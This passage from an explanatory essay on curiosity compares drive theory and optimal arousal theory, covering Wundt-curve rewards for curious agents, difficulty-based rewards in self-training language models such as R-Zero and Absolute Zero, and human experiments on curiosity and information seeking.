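Oudeyer and Kaplan also doubted that a single target could suit everything a robot senses. A robot might have precise joint sensors and a noisy camera. An error of 0.1 in the position of its arm might mean that something has hit it, while an error of 0.5 in the camera image might be normal when nothing is happening. With a target of 0.5, the robot would ignore the collision and keep watching the noise. A programmer could give each sensor its own target, but the right target might also change from one room to another, and they thought it would be difficult to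 adjust the targets automatically. They preferred to reward learning progress, which needs no target.

### The Wundt curve as a formula

Other programmers have started from Berlyne's explanation of the inverted U, in which a reward system responds to weaker stimuli than an aversion system does. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos*, give a formula from earlier research on curious agents. Each system is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero and levels off at a maximum:

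R(x) = R_max / (1 + exp(−ρ_R (x − d_R)))

P(x) = P_max / (1 + exp(−ρ_P (x − d_P)))

interest = R(x) − P(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, R is the reward and P is the punishment. For each system, ρ controls how steeply the curve rises and d is the value of x at which it reaches half its maximum.

Suppose both curves have a steepness of 10. Reward has a maximum of 1 and reaches half of it at 0.3, while punishment has a maximum of 1.5 and reaches half of it at 0.7. If x is the prediction error, the net reward is 0.05 for the wall, 0.70 for both the puzzle and the light, −0.32 for the book and −0.43 for the static.

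With the bell-shaped formula, the static earned little or no reward, but here the agent would give up some reward to get away from it. Sun and colleagues also say that aversion has a higher maximum than reward in people, and that people differ in their sensitivity to each system, so their curves peak in different places.

The light is as much of a problem as before, because the puzzle is worth only 0.66 after one visit and the agent leaves it for the light.

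The formula also has six parameters to choose, which makes the tuning problem worse. Liu and colleagues learned these parameters from data so they could predict how persuasive a sequence of product images would be. They used ratings of 20 promotional videos from the shopping site Taobao, each judged by more than 30 people. Their complete system produced sequences that people rated 9.9% more persuasive than those of the best existing method. This is a good solution when people can supply ratings, but a robot exploring on its own has no ratings of how interesting things are to learn from.

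### Curious artists and game characters

In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Rob Saunders and John Gero used the Wundt curve in a model of artistic creativity. Their agents search for novel artworks and judge how interesting each one is. An agent can send a work it finds interesting to other agents, which can reward the sender for the discovery. Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty the agents looked for to see how this affected the art and the group's social organisation.

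In a group of agents, one picture could be at the peak of one agent's curve and well past the peak of another's, because novelty depends on what each agent has already seen. An agent whose taste was far ahead of the others' would find works that interested only itself, and would gain little from sharing them.

*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* applies the Wundt curve to computer-controlled characters in games. The program calculates novelty with a model of habituation, in which a thing becomes less novel each time the character meets it. It then uses the curve to convert novelty into the character's reward. This reward is meant to keep the character's attention on one goal long enough to learn how to achieve it.

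These designs draw openly on psychology. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) bases its agents on the work of Berlyne and Wundt, with too little stimulation causing boredom and too much causing anxiety. It credits the boredom and anxiety to Wundt, although his own curve described only the pleasantness of sensations.

### A robot that stood still

Few researchers have compared a reward for moderate novelty directly with a reward for novelty itself. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, did so with a crab-like Lego robot. The robot had one motor for its left legs and one for its right, and could sense its tilt, its acceleration and the position of each motor. Merrick gave it four different rewards in turn:

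- novelty, which fell when the robot repeated a posture and recovered when it did other things
- interest, which was highest for moderate novelty and used two sigmoids
- competence, which depended on how well the robot had learned to predict its own rewards
- a random number, for comparison

Merrick tested each reward in five runs of about 30 minutes, and measured how much of that time the robot spent in repeated cycles of movement, as a sign that it had learned something. All three motivated versions spent significantly more time in cycles than the random one, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The interest reward produced some of the longest cycles, up to 106 postures, though these had no clear function. The robot did not learn to walk with any of the rewards.

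Merrick had reason to expect the interest reward to do better than the novelty reward, since sensor noise might have distracted the novelty-seeking robot. The noise didn't distract it, and Merrick suggests this is because any particular burst occurs too rarely for the robot to learn to seek it. Five runs per reward could easily miss a modest difference, so the result is only weak evidence that the two rewards are equally good, but it doesn't support adding the complexity of the Wundt curve.

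When Merrick removed the penalty for very low novelty from the interest reward, the robot kept its starting posture for the whole run. The reward for that posture fell to a small positive number, but the robot assigned a value of zero to every posture it hadn't tried, so staying still always had a slightly higher value.

The five-object example has the same flaw. With the two sigmoids above, the reward for looking at the wall is 0.05. An agent that started there and assumed everything else was worth 0 would never leave. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward would make the wall worth −0.05, and the agent would look at something else.

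Dullness had to be unpleasant for Merrick's robot, as it is on Hebb's curve but not on the Wundt curve, because nothing else would make the robot try anything. Programmers more often get an agent to explore by making it act at random some of the time, or by making it assume high rewards from things it hasn't tried, and neither method requires dullness to be unpleasant.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

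Another way to avoid a fixed target is to let an agent learn whether to seek or avoid surprise. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) presents such an agent. The agent measures surprise with the same formula as the free-energy principle, using probabilities based on what it has seen so far in the episode (one run of the task). For a whole episode, it is rewarded either for surprise or for the lack of it.

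A simple learning procedure called a bandit chooses between the two. It favours whichever option has scored better so far, with a bonus for an option it has rarely tried. The score for an episode is

|entropy of what the agent saw − entropy for a random agent| / entropy for a random agent

Suppose a random agent sees situations with an entropy of 10. If seeking surprise raises this to 16, the score is 0.6. If avoiding surprise lowers it to 8, the score is only 0.2, so the bandit comes to favour seeking. Because a random agent can't respond to what it sees, Hugessen and colleagues reasoned that a large departure from its entropy, in either direction, is a sign that a learning agent has gained control over its surroundings.

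They tested the agent without giving it any points from the games:

| Environment | What the agent came to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, where nothing moves | Seek surprise | Reached the goal consistently |
| *Tetris*, where blocks keep falling | Avoid surprise | Survived to the end of the 200-step games |
| Large field of moving butterflies | Avoid surprise | Caught more than half the butterflies |
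| Small field of moving butterflies | Seek surprise | Learned to avoid the butterflies |

Catching butterflies reduces surprise because it leaves fewer things moving. An agent that only avoided surprise was good at catching them but stood still in the maze, while an agent that only sought surprise could solve the maze but didn't catch the butterflies. Only the adaptive agent did well in both the maze and the large field.

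The small field shows the limits of the method. The butterflies there were so close together that even a random agent caught most of them. Catching them therefore differed little from random behaviour, and the adaptive agent differed from it at least as much when it avoided them. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that their agent scored well in all the environments built to test the idea, but their results for the small field contradict this.

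In simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent did about as well in *Freeway* as an agent trained on the score, and nearly as well in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, skilled play and random play produce similar amounts of entropy, so neither seeking nor avoiding surprise was a useful guide to playing well. In the original version of *Freeway*, the adaptive agent scored slightly more than one that only sought surprise, and an agent that only avoided surprise scored nothing.

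The agent seeks stimulation in a quiet place and reduces it in a chaotic one, as optimal arousal theory would predict, but it has no preferred level of stimulation. Once the bandit has settled on raising or lowering surprise, the agent does so as far as it can. In Hebb's theory, an animal in the maze would stop looking for surprises once it had enough, and might start again later. Hugessen and colleagues cite Friston's work on avoiding surprise and Schmidhuber's on seeking it, but neither Hebb nor Berlyne.

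Sun and colleagues describe an earlier design by Fickinger and colleagues that is closer to the cycle of boredom and exploration in optimal arousal theory. It has two competing policies, one that looks for surprising situations and one that tries to make them predictable again. As each improves, the other's task becomes harder. According to Hugessen and colleagues, this competition can make training unstable.

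### Moderate difficulty in training language models

Rewards can also favour moderate difficulty. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for the pleasure of a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. Oudeyer and Kaplan considered rewarding a robot for tasks between two thresholds of difficulty, but objected that someone would have to set the thresholds by hand. They had made the same objection to a target level of novelty.

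Since 2025, researchers have favoured moderate difficulty when training language models. In a common method of training models to reason, a model answers a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. People normally supply the questions, but *LongZero* (2026) describes a line of research in which the model writes its own and learns from solving them.

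The question-writer also needs a reward. Rewarding it whenever the solver succeeded would lead it to write trivial questions, the equivalent of the blank wall, while rewarding it whenever the solver failed would lead it to write impossible or meaningless ones, the equivalent of the static.

R-Zero, a system that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards something in between. One model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer stands in for the correct one. The formula, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives it, is

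reward = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that agree with the most common one − ½|

The challenger's reward is 1 if four of eight answers agree (a share of 0.5), 0.5 if six agree, and 0 if all eight agree, because the question was apparently too easy. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when the challenger writes several similar questions in one batch.

According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), R-Zero trains the two models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a version of this procedure that alternates five training steps for the challenger with ten for the solver. Each time the challenger supplies new questions, the solver's accuracy drops sharply. The questions get harder as the solver improves, without anyone changing the target.

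This answers part of Oudeyer and Kaplan's objection, because a success rate of one half means the same thing in algebra and in chemistry, whereas an error of 0.5 can mean different things for a camera and a joint sensor. The way the solver learns also gives a reason to choose one half.

### Why a success rate near one half teaches most

The solver learns by comparing its answers to the same question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.5, so each correct answer is 0.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing.

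A question can therefore teach the solver something only if the results are mixed. If the solver has a probability p of answering correctly, the chance of a mixed result in eight attempts is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.99 when p is 0.5 but only 0.34 when p is 0.05, so a question that the solver gets right once in twenty attempts would be wasted about two-thirds of the time.

The chance of a mixed result hardly changes in the middle of the range, though, and is already 0.94 when p is 0.3. The advantage of one half is clearer from the number of contrasts, meaning pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Four correct and four wrong answers make 16 contrasts, while one correct and seven wrong make only 7. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and each has a probability of 2p(1 − p) of being a contrast, so the average number of contrasts is 56p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

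| Solver's success rate | Chance of a mixed result | Average number of contrasts | Average reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 14.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 2.7 | 0.05 |

R-Zero's training method, group relative policy optimisation, usually also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. This gives extra weight to a rare success, so hard questions are more useful for training than one would expect from the number of contrasts alone. However, a group of identical scores still provides no training signal.

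The last column of the table comes from a different rule. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. A task might give a program and an input and ask for the output, or give a program and an output and ask for an input that would produce it. Python, the programming language, runs the code and checks the answers. The proposer's reward is

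- 0, if every attempt at the task fails or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − the success rate, otherwise

One success in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, four successes earn 0.5, and no successes earn nothing. Almost impossible tasks therefore earn little on average, because they often produce no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward for eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With more attempts, the peak would move towards harder tasks, because they would be more likely to produce at least one success.

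Although the system trained on no questions written by people, its average score in mathematics and programming was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier models of its kind, which had trained on questions that people had selected. Training on its own programming tasks also raised the mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points. These gains come from the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the rule about difficulty contributed.

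### Questions that are hard for the wrong reason

A success rate near one half doesn't guarantee that the solver has anything to learn. If R-Zero's challenger asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and the solver says "heads" about half the time, the challenger earns a high reward for a question that, like the random light, teaches nothing. Conversely, if the solver gives the same wrong answer eight times, the question counts as too easy, even though the solver has a lot to learn from it.

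Absolute Zero is better protected because Python supplies the correct answer, but a program could still scramble a number thoroughly and output only whether the result was odd or even. The solver would guess right about half the time, so the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task the solver had almost no chance of learning.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that learn to use tools to answer questions about images, makes a similar criticism of R-Zero's reward. Uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a tool would help or whether the question would make the solver better at using one.

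Some recent systems add other signals. *Beyond Uncertainty* also rewards the challenger for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Learning What to Practice* uses a diagnosis of the solver to guide the challenger's questions, but keeps R-Zero's preference for questions that divide the solver's answers evenly.

Other researchers have applied self-written questions to new areas. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on prepared questions and answers. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model proposes a visual problem, a second writes code to draw the picture and a third solves the problem. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. If a judge gives marks out of ten instead of marking answers right or wrong, the spread of the marks can replace the success rate as a measure of how much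 the answers differ. The two measures are closely related, because when answers are scored 0 or 1, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

### The same curve for a different reason

These language-model rewards have the same inverted-U shape as Berlyne's and Hebb's curves but are justified differently. Zhao and colleagues argue that tasks a model always or never solves provide little or no learning signal. They cite earlier findings on task difficulty in training models to reason, and a similar reward from research on automatically designed training environments. *Learning What to Practice* explains the peak at one half as a preference for questions near the limit of the solver's competence. Neither explanation depends on the model's arousal or on moderate difficulty being pleasant.

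Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal reward as the model's expected improvement after training on a task. Difficulty is a substitute they can measure before training. In optimal arousal theory, moderate stimulation is itself the goal, whether or not learning follows.

The two explanations also differ on when the optimum should move. In Hebb's theory, it depends on the animal's current arousal, so an animal that has just had a fright should choose something easier than usual. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, a question's difficulty reward changes only when the solver's ability changes, regardless of how hard the previous question was.

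The best difficulty for a language model also depends on how it is trained. If the model could read a correct worked solution after each failure, it could learn from questions it never answers correctly, and the case for a success rate of one half would be much weaker.

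## Does curiosity seek uncertainty or remove it? Boredom, puzzles and unanswered questions

Someone may buy a detective novel to become curious, then lose sleep to find out who did it. Drive theory treats curiosity as an unpleasant state that the answer relieves, so it explains the lost sleep better than the purchase. Optimal arousal theory more easily explains why people buy the book, since a good mystery is pleasantly stimulating, but it has more difficulty explaining why they hurry towards an answer that ends the stimulation.

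Loewenstein (1994) argued in *The psychology of curiosity* that the theories of the 1960s never adequately explained why people voluntarily seek out curiosity. Drive theorists have several replies, and researchers have tested some of them, though not always intentionally.

### Does the relief outweigh the discomfort?

The simplest reply is that the reader expects the relief at the end to be worth the discomfort before it. This works only if the answer gives the reader something more than relief, because an answer that only removes the discomfort the question caused leaves them back where they started. For the same reason, an agent that is rewarded for reducing its drive and penalised for raising it leaves new puzzles alone.

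People will give up time and money for answers. In *The wick in the candle of learning*, Kang and colleagues found that people spent more of a limited supply of tokens, or more of their time, on answers to the trivia questions they were more curious about. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) describes two experiments with a computerised card game in which certain combinations of cards won money. Players could pay a small fee to see the cards early, and they did so even though it couldn't change what they won.

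In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) asked people to risk electric shocks for food, the secret of a magic trick or the answer to a trivia question. Winning only improved their chance of getting the answer later. Several reward-related regions deep in the brain were more active when people accepted the risk than when they refused, and the regions for food and curiosity overlapped. This fits a theory that compares curiosity to hunger, but those regions would presumably respond to any reward, so the scans don't show whether people were seeking relief or pleasant stimulation.

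How people feel afterwards is a better test. Hsee and Ruan, who ran the experiment with the trick pens, also gave people 48 buttons on a screen. Some played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, some played running water, and those marked "?" were equally likely to play either. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, people clicked about 39 buttons when most had a question mark and about 28 when most had a label. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards, and so did those whose buttons were mostly marked "?".

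The chalkboard sound may have been more unpleasant than the relief was pleasant. But in another of their experiments, people could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, and those who first had to predict how they would feel clicked on fewer. If people had already been weighing expected relief against expected disgust, asking them to predict their feelings should have made little difference.

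FitzGibbon and colleagues report a similar result without an unpleasant stimulus. Players collected money in a game but lost their winnings if they took too much risk. After stopping safely, they could find out how much more they might have won. They spent effort, time and even money on this information, although it was useless for later rounds and made them feel worse than if they hadn't looked.

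This result is compatible with drive theory in its original form, since Hull required a fall in drive, not a good mood, and a player's uncertainty did fall. But the result weakens the idea that people accept curiosity because they correctly expect to feel better overall.

### Is boredom a drive of its own?

Another reply is that the detective novel satisfies two drives in turn, because buying it relieves boredom and finishing it relieves uncertainty. Shin and Kim (2019), in *Homo Curious*, trace this idea to a theory that Myers and Miller proposed in 1954, in which monotonous surroundings give people an urge to create tension. This theory applies the homeostatic version of the exploratory drive to people.

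Suppose a reader's boredom is 3 and the novel removes it, while uncertainty about the murderer rises from 0 to 2 and later falls back to 0. Ignoring discounting, the reader's total gain is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so the reader should open the book. A reader who isn't bored gains nothing, so should leave it shut.

Hsee and Ruan's first experiment with pens helps to separate boredom from curiosity. They left 54 students with pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked, while the students waited for a study to begin. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, 27 knew which pens would shock them and 27 didn't. Those who knew clicked about two shock pens and one harmless one, which looks like boredom. Those who didn't know clicked about five. Both groups had equally little to do, so a simple need for something to happen doesn't explain the difference.

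Uncertainty made people click more pens but accept only slightly more shocks. With half the pens live, five clicks would give two or three shocks, compared with about two in the other group.

In a better-known study, Wilson and colleagues gave 55 students a sample shock and then left them alone for 15 minutes to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, report that 76% had said they would pay to avoid another shock, yet 45% gave themselves at least one. Most of those did so once or twice, but one person did it 119 times and another 190. Wilson's group concluded that people wanted to escape the effort of thinking. Those who shocked themselves didn't rate the time as more boring than the others did, and when asked why they had done it, most mentioned an interest in the shock or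 its effects.

Eder and colleagues tested the escape explanation by offering people four buttons, which delivered a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. They first set each person's familiar shock 30% above the level that person called slightly painful. People who only wanted a distraction should have chosen the weaker shock, and people especially curious about uncertain shocks should have chosen the random one.

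Neither clearly happened. Of the 70 people in the first experiment, 62 shocked themselves, with a median of ten shocks in 15 minutes. Most tried every button. The median was three presses each for the weaker and familiar shocks and two each for the stronger and random ones. People also described the waiting period as slightly pleasant. In later experiments, people whom the researchers helped to think pleasant thoughts still gave themselves painful shocks.

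Eder and colleagues conclude that many people were curious about the shocks and what the shocks would do to them. Curiosity explains well why people tried all the buttons, but less well why they kept pressing, since three presses would have shown them what the three fixed shocks felt like. People who found the wait more boring also pressed more often (a correlation of 0.31). Perhaps curiosity accounts for the first few presses and boredom for many of the rest.

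A boredom drive is therefore plausible, but any kind of stimulation would satisfy it, so the drive doesn't explain why a bored person would choose a mystery over a fairground ride. Nor does it explain why someone with an absorbing job would look forward all day to an evening crossword. Shin and Kim themselves doubt that exploration out of boredom should count as curiosity.

### Why look for the answer?

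In *Curiosity and the pleasures of learning* (2005), the psychologist Jordan Litman discussed the limits of both theories. He objected to optimal arousal theory because, if moderate curiosity is the pleasant state, it makes no sense to look for an answer that would end the pleasure and leave the person bored again. For example, a reader who enjoyed being curious would have reason to stop reading a detective novel before the last chapter.

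The best reply is that the question has pushed arousal above the preferred level, and the answer brings it back down. Suppose the preferred level is 4. If a question raises a reader's arousal to 7 and the answer lowers it to 3, the reader ends up 1 away from the preferred level instead of 3, a gain of 2. But if the question raises arousal only to 4, the same fall to 3 is a loss of 1. The reply therefore predicts that people will look up the answers to questions that agitate them and leave pleasantly intriguing ones open, which the theory's supporters may not want to accept.

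A supporter of optimal arousal theory could add that curiosity stops being pleasant if a question goes too long without progress. Each answer in a good novel raises a new question, so reading on keeps arousal near its optimal level. This explains quite well why people keep reading through the middle of a novel, but not why they want to read the last page, which answers questions without raising new ones.

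*Curiosity evolves as information unfolds* (Hsiung, Poh and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that bear on both theories. In them, 2,043 people watched short videos of a line drawing that gradually turned into a familiar object. During each video, they guessed what the object was, rated their curiosity and decided whether to keep watching. For 986 of them, stopping meant never seeing the finished drawing, while the other 1,057 could stop and jump straight to it.

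The most curious people were the most likely to keep watching. If curiosity is an unpleasant state, or a sign of too much arousal, they should have jumped to the end instead. People who could jump to the answer were less likely to continue overall, especially after a wrong guess, so the answer still had some attraction of its own.

The experiment is weaker evidence against drive theory than it first appears. The videos lasted only 20 to 30 seconds, and people may have wanted to work out the answer themselves. Curiosity also made people more likely to keep watching after they had confidently and correctly named the object. They had little uncertainty left by then, so their "curiosity" ratings probably partly reflected enjoyment of the drawing.

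### The information gap

Loewenstein's own theory keeps drive theory's idea of deprivation but applies it to missing knowledge. He proposed that curiosity arises when someone notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The reference point is the level of knowledge they want.

According to Smus's summary in *The Psychology of Curiosity*, the size of the gap depends on both the number and the share of missing facts. Someone who can name four of the five US states on the Pacific has a larger gap than someone who can name 49 of all 50, because the one missing state is 20% of the first list and only 2% of the second. Someone who can name 40 of the 50 has a larger gap than either, because ten states are missing and they make up 20% of the list.

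A larger gap in knowledge doesn't always make people more curious, because curiosity also depends on what they pay attention to. Someone who can name three US states is likely to think about those three, while someone who can name 47 is more likely to think about the three they don't know. Somewhere in between, attention shifts to what is missing, and learning more can then increase curiosity. Hunger in Hull's drive theory works differently, because a rat's first few meals don't make it hungrier.

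A study that Loewenstein cites supports this emphasis on a particular gap. People could uncover the squares of a grid. For some, each square hid a different animal, and for others, each hid part of a single animal. The people with the single animal uncovered more squares. A need for novelty alone would predict the opposite, because the other group would have seen something completely new each time.

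In another study, experimenters put schoolchildren into discussion groups designed to produce either disagreement or agreement. Afterwards, 45% of the children in the disagreement groups gave up a break to watch a film, compared with 18% in the agreement groups. Arguing may have made the children realize there was something they didn't know, though Berlyne could also have explained the result by conflict between competing ideas.

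The theory explains specific exploration better than either of its predecessors, because only the missing fact can close a particular gap. But making curiosity depend on *noticing* ignorance doesn't solve the problem of the detective novel and, if anything, makes it worse. Someone who has never heard of the murder isn't bothered by not knowing who did it, so readers create the discomfort by opening the book.

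A theorist could avoid this by treating all of a person's ignorance, noticed or not, as a source of discomfort. Discovering a question would then add no discomfort, and answering it would remove some. But people would always have to be uncomfortable about everything they don't know, which they plainly aren't.

Golman and Loewenstein, in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, offer a different solution. They distinguish not knowing an answer from being unaware of the question, and propose that people value both asking good questions and knowing the answers. Their example is a birdwatcher who notices an unfamiliar songbird and then learns its name. If being unaware of the bird is worth 0, wondering about its name −1, and knowing it 0.5, then noticing the bird lowers the value by 1 and learning its name raises it by 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

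This resolves the paradox, but the extra 0.5 comes from a liking for knowledge that is separate from relief and isn't part of drive theory. Golman and Loewenstein base this liking partly on introspection, and they say their theory doesn't predict when people will look for new questions.

A gap in knowledge doesn't by itself explain why people ignore most of what they don't know. If a gap were enough to arouse curiosity, Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) object in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, "encyclopedias would be addictive". They propose that a gap arouses curiosity only when a person judges it to be relevant and new, and feels able to cope with the answer. For example, someone who can't afford a divorce may prefer not to find out whether their spouse is having an affair.

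In *The demand for and avoidance of information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues ran five experiments on what makes people seek or avoid information. People were more inclined to obtain information that seemed important, even when they couldn't use it, and information they expected to be good news. They were also more inclined to do so when the question had come up recently. This last result fits Loewenstein's emphasis on attention and weakens the comparison between curiosity and hunger, because hunger grows with time, while people tend to stop thinking about an unanswered question.

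Drive theory is consistent with people avoiding information, because fear of bad news can outweigh curiosity just as fear of a shock can outweigh hunger. But avoidance does show that someone can be uncertain about an important matter and, on balance, want to stay that way. A model that rewards every reduction in uncertainty would wrongly predict that this person would seek the answer.

### Interest and deprivation

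Litman divided curiosity into interest and deprivation. Interest is a desire to learn something because learning it will be enjoyable. Deprivation is a more intense need to end the discomfort of not knowing, as when a name is on the tip of your tongue. FitzGibbon and colleagues say that questionnaires support a distinction between people prone to interest and people prone to deprivation.

The split between interest and deprivation answers both objections. People choose mysteries out of interest, because they expect to enjoy finding things out. Interest also leads them to look for the answer, which is part of the pleasure as well as the end of it. Deprivation explains why someone lies awake trying to remember an actor's name and feels little but relief on remembering it.

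The danger is that a theorist can wait to see how people behave and then choose the label that fits. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, make the idea easier to test by proposing when each kind should dominate. Curiosity should feel worse when the gap is small and specific and when it takes a long time to close. They describe an experiment in which researchers made people curious about a video, and those who didn't expect to see it soon felt more discomfort than those who did.

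The evidence about small gaps is weaker. One study associated tip-of-the-tongue states with feelings of deprivation, and simply not knowing the answer with interest. More recent work has also linked tip-of-the-tongue states to positive feelings, perhaps because people sense that they are close to the answer.

Hsiung and colleagues found that more curious viewers reported more enjoyment and more tension. This looks like interest and deprivation at the same time, but each viewer rated only one of the two feelings, so the experiment can't show that anyone felt both at once.

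Shin and Kim defend drive theory by separating curiosity, which they say is always unpleasant, from "situational interest", which is pleasant. Like Berlyne's definition of curiosity as discomfort, this distinction protects the theory mostly by stipulation. They also compare curiosity to appetite. People can want food without being hungry, for example when they watch someone else eat, and Shin and Kim say a favourite subject can similarly make someone want to know more without any uncertainty. If so, the desire to know doesn't require an unpleasant lack.

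Litman connected his two types to a distinction from research on food and drugs. "Wanting" is the urge to get a reward, and "liking" is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually occur together, but an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. FitzGibbon and colleagues use wanting to explain why the players paid to learn what they had missed even though the information made them feel worse.

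This challenges both older theories if they assume that people explore to feel better, whether by ending discomfort or by reaching a pleasant level of arousal. But the comparison with food is incomplete, because hunger makes people want food more, and FitzGibbon and colleagues accept that nobody has clearly identified a state that does the same for information. Uncertainty is the most likely candidate, but the evidence on whether larger gaps in knowledge produce more curiosity is inconsistent.

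### Machines that look for one answer

Most exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching something new or unpredictable. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that these bonuses produce behaviour quite unlike human curiosity. Rewarding an agent for reaching a situation encourages it to return to that situation or to similar ones, whereas a person who becomes curious in one place usually has to go somewhere else to find the answer.

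In the five-object example, an agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the hard book to the puzzle, while one trying to understand the book would set it aside and work on the puzzle first.

Information gain doesn't automatically solve this problem either. Suppose an agent wonders which of two equally likely poets wrote a poem. One page names the poet, which gives 1 bit of information. Another answers three unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with equally likely answers, which gives 3 bits. An agent rewarded for total information gain reads the second page. If a programmer rewarded only information about the poet, the agent would read the first page and stop, but the programmer would have chosen the question for it.

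*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) argues that a curious agent needs a representation of the thing it doesn't know, built from things it does know. Someone who reads about a splash of dark fluid on a white wall in a novel can think about "how the fluid got there" without knowing the answer. That representation lets the reader plan how to find out, such as by reading on or asking a friend who has finished the book.

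Their five properties are:

- The agent acts to find a particular missing piece of information.
- It stops once it has found it.
- It learns to seek out situations that make it curious.
- Each episode of curiosity is temporary.
- What it learns over many episodes fits together.

The prototype has the first three. The agent moves sideways, upwards or diagonally upwards on an 11 by 11 grid, and jumps from the top row back to the bottom. It never receives any reward from its environment. When it reaches the central square, it becomes "curious", and the program picks one of nine squares near the top as the place where its curiosity will end.

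The agent keeps two sets of values for the squares. The temporary values, V_curious, exist only while it is curious. They are negative everywhere except at the target, where they are zero, so moving towards higher values takes the agent straight there. The program then erases them. The lasting values, V, guide the agent the rest of the time, and it adjusts the value of the square it is leaving in proportion to

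δ = R + γV(next square) − [V(current square) + V_curious(current square)]

Here R is the outside reward, which is always zero. Suppose all the lasting values are still zero and the temporary value of the central square is −3. Then δ = 0 + 0 − (0 − 3) = 3, and the central square becomes more attractive. At the target, the temporary value is 0, so δ is 0 too.

Ady and colleagues ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps. The central square gained the most value, and values rose along the path leading to it, while the targets gained little. The agent learned to head for the place that made it curious and went directly from there to the target, but it didn't learn to return to old targets.

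The programmers dealt with the paradox by subtracting the temporary values. If these values represent the discomfort of not knowing, subtracting them gives the agent a lasting attraction to the square that caused the discomfort. If the program had added them as an ordinary penalty, the agent would have learned to avoid the centre, as drive theory's critics would expect. The agent seeks curiosity because of the sign in the formula, so its behaviour can't explain why people do.

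The prototype also leaves out the hardest parts. The programmers chose which square would make the agent curious and told it where to go next, and nothing it finds there answers a question. Ady and colleagues present the prototype as a proof of concept and say they haven't tackled how an agent could recognise a gap in its own knowledge or predict what would fill it. Other programs, such as Go-Explore, already travel directly to a chosen state before exploring from it, so planning a route is the easier part.

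## Do people and animals prefer moderate novelty?

Drive theory and optimal arousal theory also differ on how much novelty is most attractive. In Berlyne's early theory, novelty arouses the curiosity drive, so an animal should be most curious about the most novel thing around. According to optimal arousal theory, interest should rise with novelty or complexity up to a point and then fall, because very novel things are too stimulating.

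A fair test needs a wide range of stimuli. If even the most complex one is only moderately complex, both theories predict a steady rise in interest. The test also has to show that interest falls at the top of the range. Researchers often fit a curve with a squared term and treat a statistically significant squared term as evidence of a peak, but the term may be significant only because the rise slows down. For example, suppose novelty runs from 0 to 4 and interest equals novelty − 0.1 × novelty². Interest then goes from 0 to 0.9, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4, rising by less at each step but never falling.

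A preference for moderate novelty would count against Berlyne's early theory, but not against every drive theory. If a drive for stimulation works like hunger, an animal can get too much stimulation, just as it can eat too much.

### When infants look away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed animations to 42 infants aged seven to eight months. In each animation, a patterned box opened repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a fixed probability, which differed between animations. The animation stopped when the infant had looked away for one second.

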